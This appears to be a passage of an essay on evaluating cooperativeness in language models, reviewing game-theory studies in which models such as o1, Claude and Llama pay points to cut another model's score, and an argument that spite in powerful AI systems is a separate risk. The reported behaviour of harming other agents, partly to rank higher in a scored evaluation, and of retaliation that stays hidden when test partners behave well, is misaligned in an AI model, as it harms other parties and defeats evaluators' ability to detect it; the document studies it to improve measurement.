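A score can also mislead if it treats punishment as spite. Li and Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95. o1 also gave away slightly less in the dictator game. But it punished less often too. When another player took points from a third, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials, and o1 did so in 59.

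Suppose an evaluator averages all six games in the study. If punishment counts as cooperative, the score falls from .60 for GPT-4o to .25 for o1, a drop of .36 before rounding. If punishment counts as uncooperative, the score falls from .70 to .51, a drop of only .19. The reverse coding hides about half of the change because o1 gets credit for no longer punishing.

Google's models showed the same pattern, but the results for DeepSeek and Anthropic were mixed. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave less than its ordinary model but punished the taker slightly more often, in 100 trials instead of 95. Reasoning didn't consistently reduce punishment, so an evaluator can't correct for the effect with one adjustment.

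Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping others but doesn't attack them. Their games can't fully support this, because every chance to do harm came after another player had behaved badly. Envy may also explain the apparent punishment. A model that had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back had 50 points left, while the partner had 200. An envious agent with a β of −.5 would give up 6 points to remove 30 from that partner, whether or not the partner had done anything wrong.

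*Outraged AI* (2025) uses a design that helps with this problem. The model sees how a dictator has split 30 points with someone else, and can pay between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the dictator's earnings to nothing. An agent that does this to a dictator who split the points evenly isn't enforcing fairness. But less fair dictators also keep more, so envy could still explain why an agent does this to them more often. The study lacks a control in which chance produces the same payoffs. If an agent reduced earnings after a dictator's unfair split but not after the same split by chance, it was probably punishing the dictator.

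### A test of envy in language models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, let eight language models give up points to hold another model back. A model first chose one of four options. It then learned that it was ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and could change its choice. Finally, it learned what the other model had supposedly chosen, and could change its choice again. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

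One set contained (5,7), (4,2), (1,−1) and (−3,−5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose (4,2) on every turn, giving up 1 point to reduce the other model's score by 5. The gap is 2 points in both (5,7) and (4,2), so an equal dislike of being ahead and behind can't explain the choice. In the formula, an agent prefers (4,2) only if its two β values add up to less than −.5. The spiteful agent in the table, whose values add up to −1, meets this condition. The agent averse to inequality, whose values add up to zero, doesn't, and the envious agent would be indifferent.

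A wish to win explains the choice at least as well as spite does. The prompt described a scored evaluation, and Claude justified its choice partly by saying that a modest lead was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. If the model expected its rank to matter, lowering the other score was a way to rank higher. The researchers could test this by telling the models that nobody will compare their scores.

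Ramamoorthy and colleagues also interpret the choices inconsistently. They say that Claude's choice maximises its relative advantage under an ethical justification, but call Mistral Small cooperative for reliably choosing the same option. They report lower envy scores for Mistral than for any other model, which can't be right if Mistral chose exactly as Claude did.

Stronger evidence of spite would come from models that gave up more points than they needed to get ahead. Alibaba's Qwen did this in one conversation, switching from (5,7) to (1,−1) after the other model made an aggressive choice. The switch lowered Qwen's score by 4 points and the other model's by 8. Choosing (4,2) would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points, so it seems to have given up those points to do more harm. But it was responding to a provocation, so revenge is a better explanation than spite.

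Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a better candidate for spite. In a set of payoffs where larger leads came with different point totals, it moved towards options that lowered its own score and hurt the other model badly. Moving from (4,1) to (2,−2) in that set loses Llama 2 points and the other model 3, which fits the formula only if β is below −2. But Llama started with moderate choices and became harsher after receiving news about the contest. The opening choice is the cleanest measure of spite because the other model hasn't done anything yet.

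The study also gave the models questionnaires, and average envy ratings on one of them ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Mistral, supposedly the least envious player, gave ratings as high as 6.36. Self-reports therefore can't replace games in which players must give up some of their own payoff to harm others.

### Why spite in AI may be a separate risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, argues that spite deserves separate attention. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness if the agent values the harm itself, but not punishment meant only to deter.

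Their main concern is conflict between powerful AI systems. Spite makes a fight seem less bad, because the agent values the other side's losses, and it makes victory more attractive. Suppose two agents can settle at (5,5) or fight, which leaves the winner with 4 points and the loser with none. A selfish agent that is certain to win still prefers to settle. A spiteful one with a β of −.5 values victory at 4 + .5 × 4, or 6, so it prefers a fight that destroys 6 of the 10 points. A very spiteful system might also cause suffering outside any conflict, because it values the suffering itself.

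Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect advanced agents to protect their existing preferences. If developers fail to give an AI system the goals they intended, they might still be able to make it less spiteful, and that change could last. The Center's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* adds that if an AI system ends up with the wrong goals, it is better for it to be indifferent to people than malicious. A cooperativeness total obscures this difference because an agent can lose the same number of points by being stingy or by being cruel.

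Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest against the others, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. Training on human examples could teach a model to retaliate even when it gains nothing. A reputation for spite can also benefit an agent, because others give in to an agent that seems willing to accept losses in a fight.

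Agents may learn to cooperate because each would retaliate forever after a single betrayal. If no agent betrays another during training, they never carry out the threat, so training does nothing to make it less extreme. Such an agent would also have a perfect record in any test where its partners behave well. An evaluator would need to include partners that make a small mistake and measure how severely the agent responds.

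This argument is about future systems, and none of the experiments above shows that current models value harm for its own sake. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in a system whose goals have gone wrong. They also say that a less spiteful AI system might get worse deals from hostile ones, though they expect this effect to be small. But the case for measuring spite separately doesn't require much confidence in these predictions, because adding a few money-burning games takes little effort, and a total that hides their results would make a problem harder to notice.

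### Four ways to report harm

An evaluator can publish separate scores for generosity and restraint, set a ceiling on harm, use the lowest indicator as the score, or publish the full profile. These methods treat agents A and D very differently:

| Method | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .70 | .48 |
| Generosity and restraint | .87 and .20 | .30 and 1.00 |
| Ceiling of 10% on harm | Fails | Passes |
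| Lowest indicator | .20 | .30 |
| Full profile | .90, .90, .80, .20 | .30, .30, .30, 1.00 |

The two scores show that A is generous and harmful while D is neither. They don't determine which agent is better, so a buyer who combines them has to decide how much generosity offsets harm, and can weigh the two differently for different uses. Punishment needs to be recorded separately because in studies of people it forms a distinct factor from cooperation, and because counting it as harm would penalise agents that help to maintain cooperation. D's restraint score of 1.00 doesn't show whether D would punish a cheat.

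A ceiling sets a maximum rate of harm to blameless partners, and no amount of generosity can make up for exceeding it. Any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, since an agent that does harm in 11% of its chances is hardly worse than one at 9%. It is therefore best to base the ceiling on how much damage is tolerable in the intended use, then check whether the decision depends on the exact number. A fails every ceiling below 80%, so it can safely be excluded. B fails at 10% but passes at 35%, so the decision about B depends on the ceiling chosen.

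A ceiling also requires more testing than an average. If D did no harm in 25 chances, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of harm is below about 11%. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 chances without harm, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299, assuming that the chances are independent.

A more serious objection is that a strict ceiling could remove agents whose punishments keep others honest. Applying the ceiling only to unprovoked harm avoids this, but an agent might treat a trivial slight as a provocation. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a provocation and how severe a punishment may be. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* similarly separates punitiveness, a tendency to punish out of proportion, from useful deterrence. It also recommends checking whether different tests of such a property agree and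 whether small changes in wording alter the result.

The geometric mean only limits compensation, whereas scoring an agent by its lowest indicator prevents it completely. But this method treats a lack of generosity as equivalent to harm. D scores .30 because it gives little and A scores .20 because it burns money, so the small gap in scores conceals the most important difference between them. An agent that gave nothing and hurt nobody would score zero, below A. Measurement error also biases the score downward. If an agent's true value is .70 on all four indicators and each has an independent standard error of .08, its lowest measured value will be about .62 on average. The method works better within restraint alone, where the evaluator can report the highest rate of harm across several conditions, such as when the agent is ahead, behind or unobserved.

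A full profile preserves the most information, but it is hard to use for a quick decision. It also reveals spite only if it includes the right conditions. Even A's restraint of .20, which means it did harm in 80% of its chances, is an average. Suppose half of its chances to burn money came when it was ahead and half when it was behind. Even if A did harm every time it was behind, it must have done harm in 60% of its chances when ahead to reach 80% overall, and neither envy nor aversion to inequality explains that. B's 30% rate of harm could consist of 60% when behind and none when ahead, in which case B might simply dislike inequality. A profile that separates the two positions would show whether B's harm follows this pattern.

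The most defensible way to combine the measures when choosing an agent is to set a ceiling on unprovoked harm, then compare generosity among the agents that pass. With a ceiling of 10%, only C and D pass, and C is more generous (.57 versus .30). The profile should accompany the result, because D might still be the better choice where its partners are likely to exploit a generous agent.
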